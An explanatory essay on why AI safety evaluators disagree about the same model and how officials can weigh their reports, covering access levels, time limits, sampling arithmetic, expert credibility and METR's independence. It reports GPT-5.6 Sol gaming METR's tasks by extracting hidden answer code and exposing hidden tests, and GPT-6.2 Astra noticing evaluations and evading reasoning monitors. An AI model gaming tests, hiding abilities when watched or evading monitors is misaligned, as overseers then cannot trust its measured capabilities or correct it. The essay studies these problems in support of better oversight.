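Two honest and skilful teams can reach opposite conclusions about the same model because each team decides which version to test, what tools to give it, which tasks to set and how to score them. Questioning the testers would reveal these choices. An official who doesn't know about them may put the difference down to incompetence or bias.

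### Which version did they test?

A developer usually has several versions of a model at once, such as the public product, a copy without safeguards for testers, and unreleased successors. In December 2026 UK AISI published results from its hardest hacking test, a simulated company network called Zero Energy that it had spent five months building. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra broke in on all 12 attempts and the older GPT-5.6 Sol never did, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* (2026). The institute tested the models without their usual safeguards against helping with attacks, on a network with no human defenders, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI models crack ‘hardest’ British cybersecurity test* (2026).

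This is strong evidence of what the model can do, but it doesn't show what a customer could get from the public version. Someone who gave the public version the same task might record 12 refusals. An official would then have two accurate reports, one about a dangerous ability and one about an effective safeguard. The ability matters as soon as someone finds a jailbreak, but an official who saw only the second report could miss it. That is why Uuk wanted the Commission to have access to both versions.

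Including unreleased models can also change a finding. METR spent 11 weeks at Anthropic in 2026 studying how fast the company's models were improving. The blogger thezvi, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, grants that the public models alone could suggest steady progress with one jump, at Claude Mythos. When METR included unreleased models, it estimated that benchmark scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* (2026). The 95% confidence interval, roughly the range of values that fit the data, was 1.5 to 2.8. Outsiders can't check the full analysis because Anthropic redacted the most important evidence, according to Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026).

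### How much could they see?

*Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) separates three aspects of access: what evaluators can do with the model, what the developer tells them about it, and how long they have. Charnock and colleagues combine these into three access levels, which they believe match the standards of "appropriate" access in the EU's code of practice for general-purpose models. Developers can sign the code to help show that they comply with the AI Act.

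| Level | What evaluators get | Errors that remain |
|---|---|---|
| AL1 (black-box) | Prompts and outputs, including the model's written reasoning; versions without refusal training; classifiers on or off; basic information about training and safeguards; at least 20 working days | Missing whatever the chosen prompts don't trigger; mistaking poor prompting for a weak model |
| AL2 (grey-box) | Also further training on the evaluators' own data, the probabilities of possible next words, classifier responses and a detailed account of the developer's test methods | Missing behaviour that only the model's internals would reveal; accepting results that the developer's full records would contradict |
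| AL3 (white-box) | Also the model's internal states and the power to change them, the classifiers themselves and the developer's full test reports; more than 20 working days | Misreading the internals; testing a version that the developer then changes; choosing the wrong task or comparison |

At AL1, testers can try only a tiny share of all possible prompts, so their results depend heavily on which ones they think of. Charnock and colleagues write that black-box methods have proved unreliable for finding jailbreaks and backdoors, which are hidden triggers that change a model's behaviour. AL2 helps testers find rare answers because they can see word probabilities. If a model has a 2% chance of starting a harmful answer with a certain word, they can see that without waiting for the word to come up. Further training can also bring out abilities that prompts don't reach.

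AL3, or white-box access, should give the most accurate results, because testers can look inside the model for signs of an ability or intention that its output doesn't reveal. But when Charnock and colleagues wrote in January, no outside evaluator had tried it on a closed commercial model. Their evidence for its value comes from models that anyone can download.

More access can also correct an overestimate. A model may do well on a test because it saw the questions in training, and a tester who knows nothing about the training data could mistake memorized answers for skill.

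Evaluators may get the model access that AL1 specifies but much less than its 20 working days. Outside testers had only a week with Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. Charnock and colleagues don't think access of one kind makes up for a lack of another, since testers need time to use whatever they receive.

### How hard did they try?

Testers run a model inside a harness, the software that gives it tools and manages its work step by step. On ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar puzzles, GPT-6 Astra scored 99.9% with a harness that rival developers can't use and 62.7% with the benchmark's neutral one, according to Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era*. The neutral harness is better for comparing Astra with other models, but an official who wants to know what Astra can do with the best available help would want the higher score.

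Time limits can have an even larger effect. Engadget reports that GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest successful run on Zero Energy took 5 hours and 18 minutes, and its median run took about 15 hours. A tester who stopped every run after five hours would have reported no successes, and one who stopped after ten hours would have missed at least half of them. The median run cost only $168, so a hurried evaluator might have been limited much more by time than by money.

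Evaluators also need time to prepare. Dave Kasten of Palisade Research, a non-profit that studies AI capabilities, told NPR that outside testers often get just 10 to 14 days' notice before a public release. According to Charnock and colleagues, evaluators with three weeks or less usually can't design new tests, adapt old ones or rerun those that failed. A team with a ready-made set of tests may therefore find more than an equally good team that starts from nothing.

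If only one of two teams succeeds with the same version and task, its result therefore usually counts for more, unless the model cheated.

### Three scores for GPT-5.6 Sol

METR's best-known measure is the time horizon. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines the 50% time horizon as the length of task, measured by how long it takes a person, at which a model is expected to succeed half the time. It measures the difficulty of the tasks a model can manage, not how long the model can work. A model that completes a two-hour task is typically several times faster than a person.

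METR estimates how long a human expert needs for each of more than a hundred tasks in programming, machine learning and computer security. It then runs the model six times on each task and fits an S-shaped curve relating the model's chance of success to the length of the task. The chance is high for tasks that take people a few minutes and falls as the tasks get longer. The time horizon is the task length at which the curve crosses 50%.

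In June 2026 METR (2026) applied this method to GPT-5.6 Sol before its release. METR detected a higher rate of cheating in Sol than in any public model it had tested with its standard harness. METR defines cheating as exploiting a bug in the test environment or using a strategy the task forbids. In one task, Sol extracted hidden source code that gave the expected answer. In another, it put code in its trial submissions to reveal the hidden tests that would decide its score.

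Suppose Sol attempts one long task six times. It solves the problem honestly once, fails honestly twice and cheats three times. If evaluators count cheating as failure, Sol's success rate is one in six, or 17%. If they count cheating as success, the rate is four in six, or 67%. If they discard the cheating runs, it is one in three, or 33%. METR applied these same three rules to its real results.

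| Treatment of cheating | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failure (METR's standard rule) | About 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard | About 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as success | Over 270 hours | Not given |

The case for counting cheating as failure is that the model didn't do the task. Copying an answer key doesn't show that a model can do the same work without one. But a model that cheats might have been able to solve the problem honestly, so this rule can underestimate the model's ability.

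Counting cheating as success makes sense if evaluators only care whether the model achieves the goal. Someone worried about hacking might regard an exploit against the test as evidence of hacking skill. But the 270-hour figure is an extrapolation. It equals nearly seven working weeks, while METR's tasks take people a day at most, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*. Because so many long tasks are marked as successes, the curve doesn't fall to 50% until far beyond the longest task tested.

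Discarding the cheating runs left METR with no data for several of the most informative long tasks. The interval for the 71-hour estimate runs from less than two working days to more than five working years. Discarding runs can also bias the estimate. If Sol cheated mostly when it was stuck, the remaining runs are the ones that were going well, and the estimate is too high.

METR warned that it did not consider "any of these numbers to represent a robust measurement" of Sol's capabilities. It also believes the wording of prompts and task instructions can affect how often a model cheats, so another competent team using different wording might have had fewer doubtful runs to classify.

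METR still judged that Sol was not significantly beyond the best existing models in software and research tasks and could not fully automate AI research. It based this judgement on the long-term trend and on other benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared. An official would be misreading the report if they cited the 11.3 hours as the basis for that judgement or the 270 hours as evidence against it.

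### Which tasks, and compared with whom?

METR's tasks are self-contained and a computer can score them, whereas OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) gives estimates for its own researchers' work. By October, OpenAI's agents completed about 46% of tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and 35% of those that would take four to eight. This puts their 50% success point at perhaps two or three hours, far below the lowest of METR's three estimates for Sol. Success also varied widely by type of work, with rates of 79% for monitoring training runs and 25% for writing code for the systems that run finished models.

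Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, uses such data to argue that charts like METR's badly overstate what AI can do in real work. His argument is strong against anyone who treats a time horizon as a forecast of office work, but weaker against METR, which states that its tasks are cleaner than most real jobs and that models do worse on messy ones. In November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) updated METR's measurements in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, adding longer and more open-ended tasks, including one in which models had to design new AI evaluations. METR's staff considered none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

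Even a modest change in the tasks can alter the result for the same model. When METR (2026) enlarged its task set in January, its estimate for GPT-5 rose by 55% and its estimate for one version of GPT-4 fell by 57%.

A model's measured time horizon also depends on the people it is compared with. METR hires skilled professionals who don't know the project in advance, and it averages the times of those who succeed. These professionals probably take longer than someone who already knows the code, which makes the model's horizon look longer. But leaving out the people who failed makes the tasks look shorter than they are. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, recalculated the horizons with the failed attempts included, and they rose by 28% to 47%, though the rate at which they double hardly changed. Witkin's more basic objection, in *Against the METR graph*,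 is that METR's human sample is very small and drawn largely from its staff's own peers.

Evaluators testing for dangerous abilities can compare a model with very different baselines. Suppose novices using a model plan a laboratory procedure correctly 30% of the time. The model seems to add little if novices with a search engine manage 25%, looks like a worrying advance if novices using last year's model managed 10%, and still looks weak if experts manage 80%. Anthropic's reply about Fable 5, that weaker models could find the same flaws, depended on this choice of baseline.

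Comparing a new model with a search engine or an existing model shows what it adds to the tools an attacker already has. Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues (2026), in a research agenda with more than 100 contributors, call for more "uplift studies", which measure how much a model increases a would-be attacker's abilities. Comparing the model with experts instead tests whether it could replace a skilled person whom the attacker would otherwise have to recruit.

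### When "not found" doesn't mean "absent"

Chance alone can produce a disagreement. Suppose a model has a 5% probability of showing some dangerous behaviour in any one run, and the runs are independent. The probability that a run doesn't show it is 0.95, so the probability that 20 runs all miss it is 0.95 multiplied by itself 20 times:

0.95²⁰ ≈ 0.36

Suppose a model shows a behaviour in 5% of runs. A team that does 20 independent runs and makes no mistakes will still report "not found" about 36% of the time. If two teams each run this same test, the probability that one finds the behaviour and the other doesn't is 2 × 0.36 × 0.64, or about 46%.

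If a behaviour occurs in 5% of runs, a team needs 59 runs to reduce its chance of missing it to below 5%. Twenty clean runs rule out, with 95% confidence, only behaviours that occur in more than about 14% of runs. A report that a behaviour was "not found in 20 runs" is therefore much more useful than one that omits the number of runs.

Rarer behaviours are even harder to detect. If a model does something once in 10,000 runs on average, a test of 1,000 runs will miss it about 90% of the time. But if a million people each used that model once in a day, the behaviour might occur a hundred times.

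Small samples also make estimates of a model's capability less precise. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) reports that METR's interval for Claude Opus 4.6's time horizon ran from 5 to 66 hours. METR's David Rein called the measurement "extremely noisy". Opus could solve some of the hardest tasks in the set, so it failed too few to show where its abilities ended. METR now treats any horizon above 16 hours as unreliable when measured with this set of tasks.

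The arithmetic assumes that each run is an independent chance to see the behaviour. Twenty runs with the same ineffective prompt are closer to one attempt than to 20. If the prompt can't trigger the behaviour, more runs won't help, and the team needs a different prompt or deeper access.

### What if the model notices the test?

A model that recognises a test may behave better than usual or hide what it can do. Bengio and colleagues describe this as a major challenge to safety testing in practice. In *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, thezvi writes that OpenAI reported that GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of noticing evaluations than GPT-6 Astra. GPT-6.2 Astra was also better in some tests at evading monitors that read its written reasoning.

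Suppose the model in the previous example misbehaves in 5% of the runs it doesn't recognise as tests, but recognises 80% of tests and never misbehaves in those. Testers would then see misbehaviour in only 1% of runs, and a team that did 20 runs would miss it 82% of the time. If the model recognised every test, testers would never see the misbehaviour. A team with more realistic tests could therefore find misbehaviour that a team with many more runs had missed.

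Evaluators may also disagree about what a clean result means. GPT-5.6 Sol cheated and hid misbehaviour in fairly obvious ways, which METR found somewhat reassuring because it suggested that OpenAI would also detect worse tendencies. METR might worry more about a future model that showed far fewer signs of misbehaviour, since it might have learned to avoid detection. Another evaluator could reasonably take the same change as evidence that training had worked. Ordinary tests before release can't show which interpretation is right, and METR thinks evaluators would need deep access to the developer's internal systems to find out.

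### Which disagreements can more testing settle?

An official with two conflicting reports can ask both teams to predict the result of rerunning an agreed test. If their predictions differ, they disagree about a fact, and more testing can often settle it. UK AISI could add human defenders to the network to see whether GPT-6.2 Astra would get into Zero Energy. Someone could close the loopholes in METR's long tasks and rerun them to see whether GPT-5.6 Sol could solve them honestly. If one team found a behaviour in 20 runs and the other didn't, they can share their prompts and do more runs. More testing won't settle the dispute if the model recognises every test, the developer has changed the version in dispute, or the behaviour is so rare that nobody could do enough runs.

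If two teams expect the same result but describe it differently, they need a shared definition. More runs won't settle whether cheating should count as success, or which harness and human experts make a fair comparison.

According to Rodriguez in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, Anthropic has set itself a threshold, which it reaches when AI speeds up its research enough to produce two years of progress in one. In August the company said it hadn't reached the threshold. METR estimated that by October the pace of progress had roughly doubled, with a range from 1.3 to 3 times, and attributed about 80% of the speed-up to AI. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, thought Anthropic seemed to have crossed the threshold. But if AI accounts for 80% of the increase, then on the simplest reading AI alone has made progress about 1.8 times as fast, just short of the threshold. More data would narrow METR's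 range, but someone also has to decide whether the threshold refers to all the acceleration or only the part AI caused.

It is better to agree on definitions before the results arrive, because afterwards each side knows which definition helps its case. METR already had a standard rule for handling cheating when it tested Sol. The rule made Sol's score of 11.3 hours comparable with earlier scores, but METR still didn't trust it.

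Sometimes the teams agree on the result and how to describe it but disagree about acceptable risk, so one would release the model and the other wouldn't. Both might accept that the model will help with an attack once in 10,000 requests and that its safeguards inconvenience many harmless users. Evaluators can estimate those numbers, but their technical skill gives them no special authority to decide how much danger the public should accept in return for a useful product. That decision belongs to officials who answer to the public, and they should present it as their own judgment, not as a test result.

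## Do agencies side with the evaluator who looks most credible?

An official with two conflicting reports and no time for more tests has to decide which evaluator to believe. In *Experts*, the philosopher Alvin Goldman (2001) asks how a novice, someone with no reliable opinions of their own on a subject, can reasonably trust one expert over another. He compares this to choosing between two eyewitnesses to a crime. A juror who didn't see the crime can still find out whether each witness was there and how good their eyesight is.

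Goldman also imagines sitting in a parked car with your eyes shut while a man nearby describes the passing traffic. You have some reason to believe him until you open your eyes and see that he is wearing a blindfold. Similarly, an evaluator who has only typed prompts into a model for four days can observe much less about it than one who has retrained it and looked inside it. An official can find out how each evaluator tested the model without knowing any computer science.

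### Goldman's five kinds of evidence

Goldman lists five things a novice might use to judge between experts: the experts' arguments, agreement from other experts, appraisals of the experts (including their credentials), their interests and biases, and their track records. All five are available for AI evaluators, though mostly in weak form.

A novice can use experts' arguments in two ways. The first is to follow the reasoning and check it, but in a technical dispute the novice can't check most of the premises. The second is to watch how the experts respond to each other. If one expert answers every objection and the other never manages to, Goldman treats that as some evidence of who knows more. He doesn't mean fluency, since a well-coached witness can sound better informed than they are.

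Officials had little of this to go on in the Fable 5 case. No public account describes Amazon's researchers joining Amodei's calls with officials, so the officials probably never saw the two sides answer each other. Anthropic's tests on weaker models came out more than two weeks later.

Counting the experts who agree seems more promising, but only if they formed their views independently. Goldman points out that a guru with a thousand obedient followers is still one source, and that a rumour doesn't become more likely to be true when a fourth person repeats it. The specialists who signed the open letter against the Fable 5 controls hadn't read Amazon's report, so on the bypass itself an official could count only Moussouris's review.

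Government testers can also rely on the same source. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026) examines what each of ten national institutes did in three published joint tests of AI models. The institutes that led each exercise also ran the models. In a 2025 test of AI agents, led by Singapore and Britain, Kenya's institute built tasks about fraud and phishing and translated test data, but there is no record that it ran a model. Several institutes may endorse such a result, and their comments on the tasks may well have improved it, but an official should count how many of them ran the models.

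Credentials summarize what other experts think of an evaluator. No profession licenses AI evaluators, so officials have to judge them by their degrees, publications and past employers. Experience at a leading AI company is probably the best credential, because few other places let people work with leading models before release. But critics also mention that experience first when they question an evaluator's independence.

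Interests are often the easiest of the five to find out about, and Goldman thinks a novice should prefer an unbiased expert to a biased one if they are otherwise equal. He cites evidence that cancer-drug studies tend to favour the companies that pay for them. But this test didn't separate the sides well in the Fable 5 dispute, because Amazon and Anthropic both had money at stake and Anthropic had picked Moussouris.

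Goldman thinks track records may be the novice's best evidence. Hardly anyone today can work out whether there will be an eclipse over Santa Fe on a given day in 2130, but anyone there on that day will be able to see whether it happens. A novice who sees an astronomer get many such predictions right can recognise the astronomer's expertise without sharing it.

AI evaluators have had little time to build such a record. METR's founder started it in 2022, and its parent organisation announced the spin-out in September 2023, according to Business Standard's *What is METR, the US-based nonprofit evaluating frontier AI systems?* Even a perfect record doesn't prove much if it is short. An evaluator who is right only 80% of the time still has about a one-in-three chance of being right on all of its first five checkable findings (0.8⁵ ≈ 0.33).

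Many findings can never be checked. If an evaluator warns of a danger and the developer adds a safeguard, nobody learns what would have happened without it. A report that a safeguard holds is disproved if someone breaks the safeguard, but it is never proved, however long the safeguard lasts. Evaluators' track records are most useful in computer security, where it is clear whether an exploit works.

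Goldman calls his conclusion "decidedly mixed". Novices can sometimes identify an expert, and verified experts can then vouch for others, but novices often lack the evidence they need.

### Is a non-expert's choice arbitrary?

The legal scholar Scott Brewer is much more pessimistic in *Scientific expert testimony and intellectual due process* (1998). He imagines asking a dozen people with no mathematical training to decide whether Andrew Wiles had proved Fermat's Last Theorem, after hearing from mathematicians on both sides. Few people would trust the verdict. Brewer thinks American courts do something disturbingly similar whenever scientists disagree in front of a lay judge or jury.

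Brewer argues that a person must understand the aims and methods of science to choose between rival scientists for a good reason. Most judges and jurors lack this understanding, so they go by credentials, reputation and demeanour. He calls such choices "epistemically arbitrary", which roughly means that the chooser has no adequate grounds for thinking them correct. He adds that a legal decision that depends on such a choice isn't legally justified and violates a principle he calls "intellectual due process".

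The main question is whether a credibility cue can ever be an adequate reason to trust one expert over another. Someone who doesn't understand surgery still has a good reason to pick the surgeon with the best survival rate. Goldman could say the same of any cue that correlates with accuracy, provided the novice has reason to believe that it does. Brewer's position is stronger when both experts have excellent credentials, because the cues then give no reason to prefer either one. He is also right that people use cues without knowing whether they work.

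Brewer's criticism applies to some officials in a government department more than others. CAISI's technical staff understand how people test AI models, so they aren't novices in Brewer's sense. The officials who questioned Amodei on 12 June came mostly from the White House and the Treasury, and CAISI seems to have had little influence on them. An agency can have the expertise Brewer asks for and still choose arbitrarily if its experts don't make the decision.

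### What the experiments found

Psychologists have tested whether people rely on cues. In *Complex Scientific Testimony*, Cooper, Bennett and Sukel (1996) recruited 54 adults around Princeton, New Jersey, as mock jurors and showed them an hour-long video of a fictitious trial. A worker claimed that industrial chemicals called PCBs had given him cancer. One scientist testified for him and another for the company.

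The researchers made four versions of the video, varying only the language and credentials of the worker's scientist. He spoke either in technical jargon or in plainer language. He had either elite degrees, a post at a prestigious university and 45 published articles on cancer, or degrees from obscure colleges, a job at a large state university and far fewer articles. Four graduate students in molecular biology confirmed that the technical and plain versions contained the same information.

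| Worker's scientist | Jurors who found for the worker | Jurors' average estimate of the chance that PCBs caused the cancer |
|---|---|---|
| Technical language, elite credentials | 91% | 96% |
| Technical language, modest credentials | 64% | 49% |
| Plain language, elite credentials | 64% | 53% |
| Plain language, modest credentials | 83% | 70% |

In a study by Cooper and colleagues, elite credentials seemed to make a scientist more persuasive to jurors when his testimony was hard to follow. The credentials didn't help when he spoke plainly, and may even have hurt, although the differences in the plain versions weren't statistically significant. Cooper and colleagues explain this with a standard theory of persuasion, in which people weigh the content of a message if they can and otherwise rely on shortcuts such as the speaker's status. They also cite an experiment in which time pressure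 had the same effect as difficulty, so an agency with only a day to decide may also rely on an evaluator's credentials.

The study is small, and its main comparison is weaker than it looks. The paper reports a p-value of 0.001 for the verdicts in the technical versions, meaning that chance alone would produce a gap this large about once in a thousand trials. But the two groups had only 12 and 16 jurors. The percentages correspond to about 11 of 12 and 10 of 16, and the same test on those numbers gives a p-value of about 0.18, so chance could plausibly explain the gap. The jurors' estimates of what caused the cancer are better evidence, because the effect of credentials on them depended strongly on complexity. The video also had no cross-examination, and the jurors didn't discuss the case. Cross-examination might not have changed much, since it and opposing experts only sometimes help jurors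 see flaws in research, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *Making Science Clear in Court*.

Cooper and colleagues studied whether people follow status, and the ecologist Mark Burgman and colleagues examined whether they are wrong to in *Expert Status and Performance* (2011). Burgman's team asked groups of experts to predict how well they and their peers would do on factual questions, then compared the predictions with the scores. The experts largely agreed about who among them was best, but their rankings poorly predicted who answered accurately. Burgman and colleagues recommend asking broad groups of experts structured questions and giving them feedback, rather than seeking out the most eminent person.

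If specialists can't pick out the most accurate people in their own field, an official who goes by reputation is unlikely to do better. But the experts in these groups were all qualified, so reputation might still distinguish competent evaluators from incompetent ones, even if it can't rank the competent ones. Answering questions in a workshop is also a different task from testing a model for three weeks.

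The legal scholar Dan Kahan and colleagues found in *Cultural Cognition of Scientific Consensus* (2011) that people disagree about who counts as an expert. They showed about 1,500 American adults a fictional scientist who had a doctorate from one elite university, a post at another and membership in the National Academy of Sciences. Some participants read that he considered climate change a serious, established risk, and others read that he thought the evidence was too uncertain to conclude that. Participants then said whether he was a trustworthy and knowledgeable expert.

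People's willingness to accept him as an expert depended heavily on whether he agreed with them. When he warned about climate change, 88% of people with egalitarian and communitarian values accepted him, but only 23% of those with hierarchical and individualist values did. When he played down the risk, the second group was more likely than the first to accept him. Kahan and colleagues found similar patterns for nuclear waste and for laws on carrying handguns.

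If you already have strong evidence for a view, you have some reason to doubt an expert who denies it, so judging experts by whether they agree with you need not be pure prejudice. But if you rate experts this way, you will nearly always find that the good ones agree with you, and you will learn very little from any of them.

### Do officials behave like mock jurors?

Agency staff have several advantages over the mock jurors in these experiments, who can only watch the video. Staff can ask for the data, phone a colleague, get legal advice and compare an evaluator's new report with its earlier ones. Many also have scientific training.

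There is less evidence on officials, and most of it is about judges. *Epistemic Exceptionalism* (2019) accepts that American federal judges are exceptional in education and professional achievement, but finds their supposed superiority over jurors in handling technical evidence exaggerated at best. Judges who overrate themselves may decide they don't need a neutral expert. In 2000 the psychologists Margaret Kovera and Bradley McAuliff asked Florida judges whether they would admit a scientific study as evidence. Some read a version with a serious flaw, such as a missing control group, but the flaws made little difference to their decisions.

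Judges also seem to use cues. In 575 American rulings on challenges to expert witnesses, judges were substantially more likely to admit natural scientists than social scientists. The judges may have been going by the prestige of the discipline, or the natural scientists may have had better evidence. The rulings alone can't show which.

Values also affect how professional policy staff interpret data. In a 2019 study, the economists Sheheryar Banuri, Stefan Dercon and Varun Gauri tested employees of the World Bank and Britain's development ministry. Staff interpreted the same table of numbers less accurately when they thought it was about the minimum wage than when they thought it was about a skin cream. They were better educated than most jurors and used statistics at work, so training doesn't fully prevent this bias.

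Evidence from the US Food and Drug Administration, which has thousands of its own scientists, is more encouraging. Audrey Zhang and colleagues reported in 2019 that the agency went against 22% of its outside advisory committees' votes between 2008 and 2015, so it evidently does not just copy its advisers. In the microscope case, by contrast, the European Commission followed its expert group every time.

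Researchers do not appear to have published an experiment in which officials choose between two conflicting reports on an AI model. They could easily run one by giving regulators the same pair of reports, swapping the evaluators' names and seeing whether the decisions changed.

### A worked example with two evaluators

An example with invented numbers can illustrate how much it matters if an official picks the more famous evaluator. Before any tests, the official thinks there is a 10% chance that a model is dangerous. A famous evaluator with shallow access to the model finds nothing. Evaluators with shallow access detect 40% of dangerous models and raise a false alarm about 5% of safe ones. A lesser-known evaluator with deep access reports a danger. Evaluators with deep access detect 80% of dangerous models and raise a false alarm about 10% of safe ones.

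Imagine 1,000 such models, of which 100 are dangerous and 900 are safe. The famous evaluator would find nothing in 60 of the dangerous ones and 855 of the safe ones. An official who read only that report would put the probability of danger at:

60 ÷ (60 + 855) ≈ 7%

The clean result barely lowers the original 10%, because an evaluator who misses most dangers will give most dangerous models a clean report.

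The lesser-known evaluator would then raise an alarm about 80% of the 60 dangerous models, which is 48, and 10% of the 855 safe ones, which is 85.5. An official who used both reports would get:

48 ÷ (48 + 85.5) ≈ 36%

The official who trusts only the famous evaluator gets a probability about a fifth of the correct 36%. Trusting only the lesser-known evaluator would give an estimate that is too high, at 47%. Whether 36% is enough to justify action depends on the consequences of being wrong.

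The calculation doesn't include the evaluators' fame, which matters only if the official can infer something about their error rates from it. If the famous evaluator had also had deep access and missed only 20% of dangers, the combined figure would fall to about 16%, because its clean result would be much stronger evidence of safety. The figure would be about the same if the famous evaluator's access stayed shallow but the lesser-known one raised false alarms on 30% of safe models. An official who suspects that an unknown team is careless is right to discount its alarm, but should say by how much and why.

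Now suppose a third evaluator reports that it found nothing either, using the same prompts and the same shallow access as the famous one. On a simple count the reports are now two to one for safety. Goldman uses probability theory to show why the count is misleading. If A and B are two reports that agree, their combined weight is:

P(A | danger) / P(A | safe) × P(B | A, danger) / P(B | A, safe)

P(A | danger) is the probability that the first evaluator would make report A if the model were dangerous. The fraction on the right compares how likely the later report is for a dangerous model and for a safe one, given the earlier result. If the later team is equally likely to make its report either way, the fraction is 1 and the report adds nothing. This can happen even if the later team agrees with the earlier one only 80% of the time, or only 40%, as long as it is no more likely to agree when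 the earlier team is right than when it is wrong.

In practice, a repeat test may add a little information, because the team repeating it might happen to try a prompt that the first team missed. Suppose that after the famous evaluator finds nothing, the third evaluator also finds nothing in 95% of dangerous models and 99% of safe ones. The probability of danger then falls from 36% to 35%.

| How the official treats reports that repeat the famous evaluator's method | Probability of danger |
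|---|---|
| No repeat | 36% |
| One repeat, as nearly the same evidence | 35% |
| One repeat, wrongly as independent evidence | 26% |
| Four repeats, wrongly as independent evidence | 8% |

Four reports that largely repeat one another could almost offset the only thorough test if the official counted them as independent. This could happen even if every evaluator were honest, because evaluators who get the same limited access a few days before a release tend to try the same things.

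The 36% depends on an assumption too, namely that the first two evaluators' errors are independent once we know whether the model is dangerous. Both evaluators will tend to miss a danger that is unusually hard to bring out, so the true figure could be somewhat lower. Nobody has good estimates of real evaluators' error rates either. Officials can best use the arithmetic to decide which facts to ask about, such as how much access each team had and whether their methods overlapped.

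### Who counted as credible in 2026?

Both sides in the Fable 5 dispute appealed to the status of government testers. Officials cited the NSA and CAISI, and Anthropic cited CAISI. That status is somewhat informative, because a government tester has no product to sell and may have access to secret intelligence. But the status doesn't show how thorough a particular check was.

Political affiliation may have mattered more than technical credentials. Moussouris was well qualified, yet an official dismissed her to reporters as a "radical Democrat". This looks a lot like what Kahan and colleagues found, though it is one remark from one unnamed official. Others may have discounted her review for technical reasons that they never made public.

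Officials also judged closeness to AI companies inconsistently. David Sacks called Amazon a credible and trusted partner of Anthropic, treating its close relationship with the developer as a reason to believe its report. Sacks is also among METR's critics, according to Infobae's *Quién está detrás de METR* (2026), and Curi reports that some White House officials think METR and similar groups are too close to the leading companies. These positions can be reconciled. A partner with money at stake in a developer might be expected to protect it, so Amazon's bad news about Fable 5 was more believable than praise would have been. By the same reasoning, officials should believe METR when it criticises a company it is close to and be more careful with its reassurances.

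### The charges against METR

METR became the centre of this argument in September 2026, when Dario Amodei named it as an example of the outside evaluators that AI companies should give access similar to an employee's. In reply, Gyges (2026) argued in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that METR could not be a meaningful check on Anthropic because it has too few staff, too little independence, and no authority over the company that Anthropic couldn't revoke.

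Much of the evidence about METR's ties to AI companies comes from METR itself, which has disclosed that some of its staff have "strong social ties" to those companies' employees and that it works in a shared research centre that also hosts some of them. Gyges compares this with accounting, where an auditor who had lived with or dated the people under audit would normally be considered to have a conflict of interest. METR's founder, Beth Barnes, used to work at OpenAI and DeepMind, and Infobae reports that other staff came from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. People still move between AI companies and METR, and Curi notes that an Anthropic employee had recently left for METR.

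METR says it takes no money from the AI companies it evaluates or from their employees, but the companies do give it free access to their models and a lot of free computing. According to NPR, METR has written that this gives it an incentive to keep relations "cordial", though it says it controls its own research methods. METR announced in August that it had raised $71m in six months. Its funders include Schmidt Sciences, the Packard Foundation, the Pew Charitable Trusts and organisations linked to effective altruism.

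Bak-Coleman (2026), in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation*, extends the criticism to the AI Evaluator Forum, a group of twelve organisations that includes METR. He finds the same people and funders in many of them. One METR board member was previously a founding adviser at Transluce, another evaluator. Bak-Coleman uses Guidelight to show how entangled these groups are with industry and with effective altruist charities. Its chief executive was once OpenAI's policy and ethics adviser. He notes a few exceptions, including the Center for Democracy and Technology.

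People involved in the forum responded by pointing him to the AEF-1 standard, which has lengthy rules on independence. Bak-Coleman (2026), in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2*, thinks the rules have large gaps. He says the employment check misses recent jobs, past consulting and pending job offers, and the rules are too lenient about family and friends. He also says they can't stop an evaluator from worrying that it won't be invited back after a harsh report, and that they let an evaluator's donors hold undisclosed stakes in AI companies.

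AI companies and safety officials defended METR's staffing to Curi, saying that the research community has always been small and that people who have worked at a leading company are well suited to judging what its models can do. Their defense is reasonable because researchers are scarce. Business Standard reports that METR was struggling to hire enough of them even after it had raised the money. An agency that excluded everyone with a former colleague or a friend at an AI company would lose much of the available expertise, at least for now.

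Replacing METR with a more conventional firm doesn't remove the problem. In mid-September Anthropic announced that the consulting firm Accenture would be its first embedded outside evaluator. Accenture also has a business arrangement to promote Anthropic's AI tools to companies, according to NPR, and neither firm mentioned the possible conflict in its press release.

The two main charges against METR also imply opposite errors. Friends and former colleagues at AI companies might make it too lenient, while donors who fear AI might make it too alarmist. Its published work doesn't lean consistently either way. For example, its report on GPT-5.6 Sol was unflattering about cheating but fairly reassuring about capability. However, a handful of reports is too few to reveal a modest bias, and METR's critics would add that companies influence what it gets to see and publish.

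Shared careers and funders weaken the evidence from agreement between evaluators more than they weaken any single report. Twelve organisations whose staff trained together and worry about the same scenarios may also overlook the same things. Even if each is honest and competent, an official would be wrong to treat a statement from all twelve as twelve independent opinions. The same is true of evaluators on the other side of the argument, such as defence contractors who have all worked for the same Pentagon offices.

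### The case for deference

An agency that refused to rely on anyone's judgement would be unable to make most of its decisions. If CAISI independently repeated every outside evaluation it received, and each took 20 working days, its small staff would soon have no time for other work. Even then, officials higher up would have to decide whether to trust CAISI.

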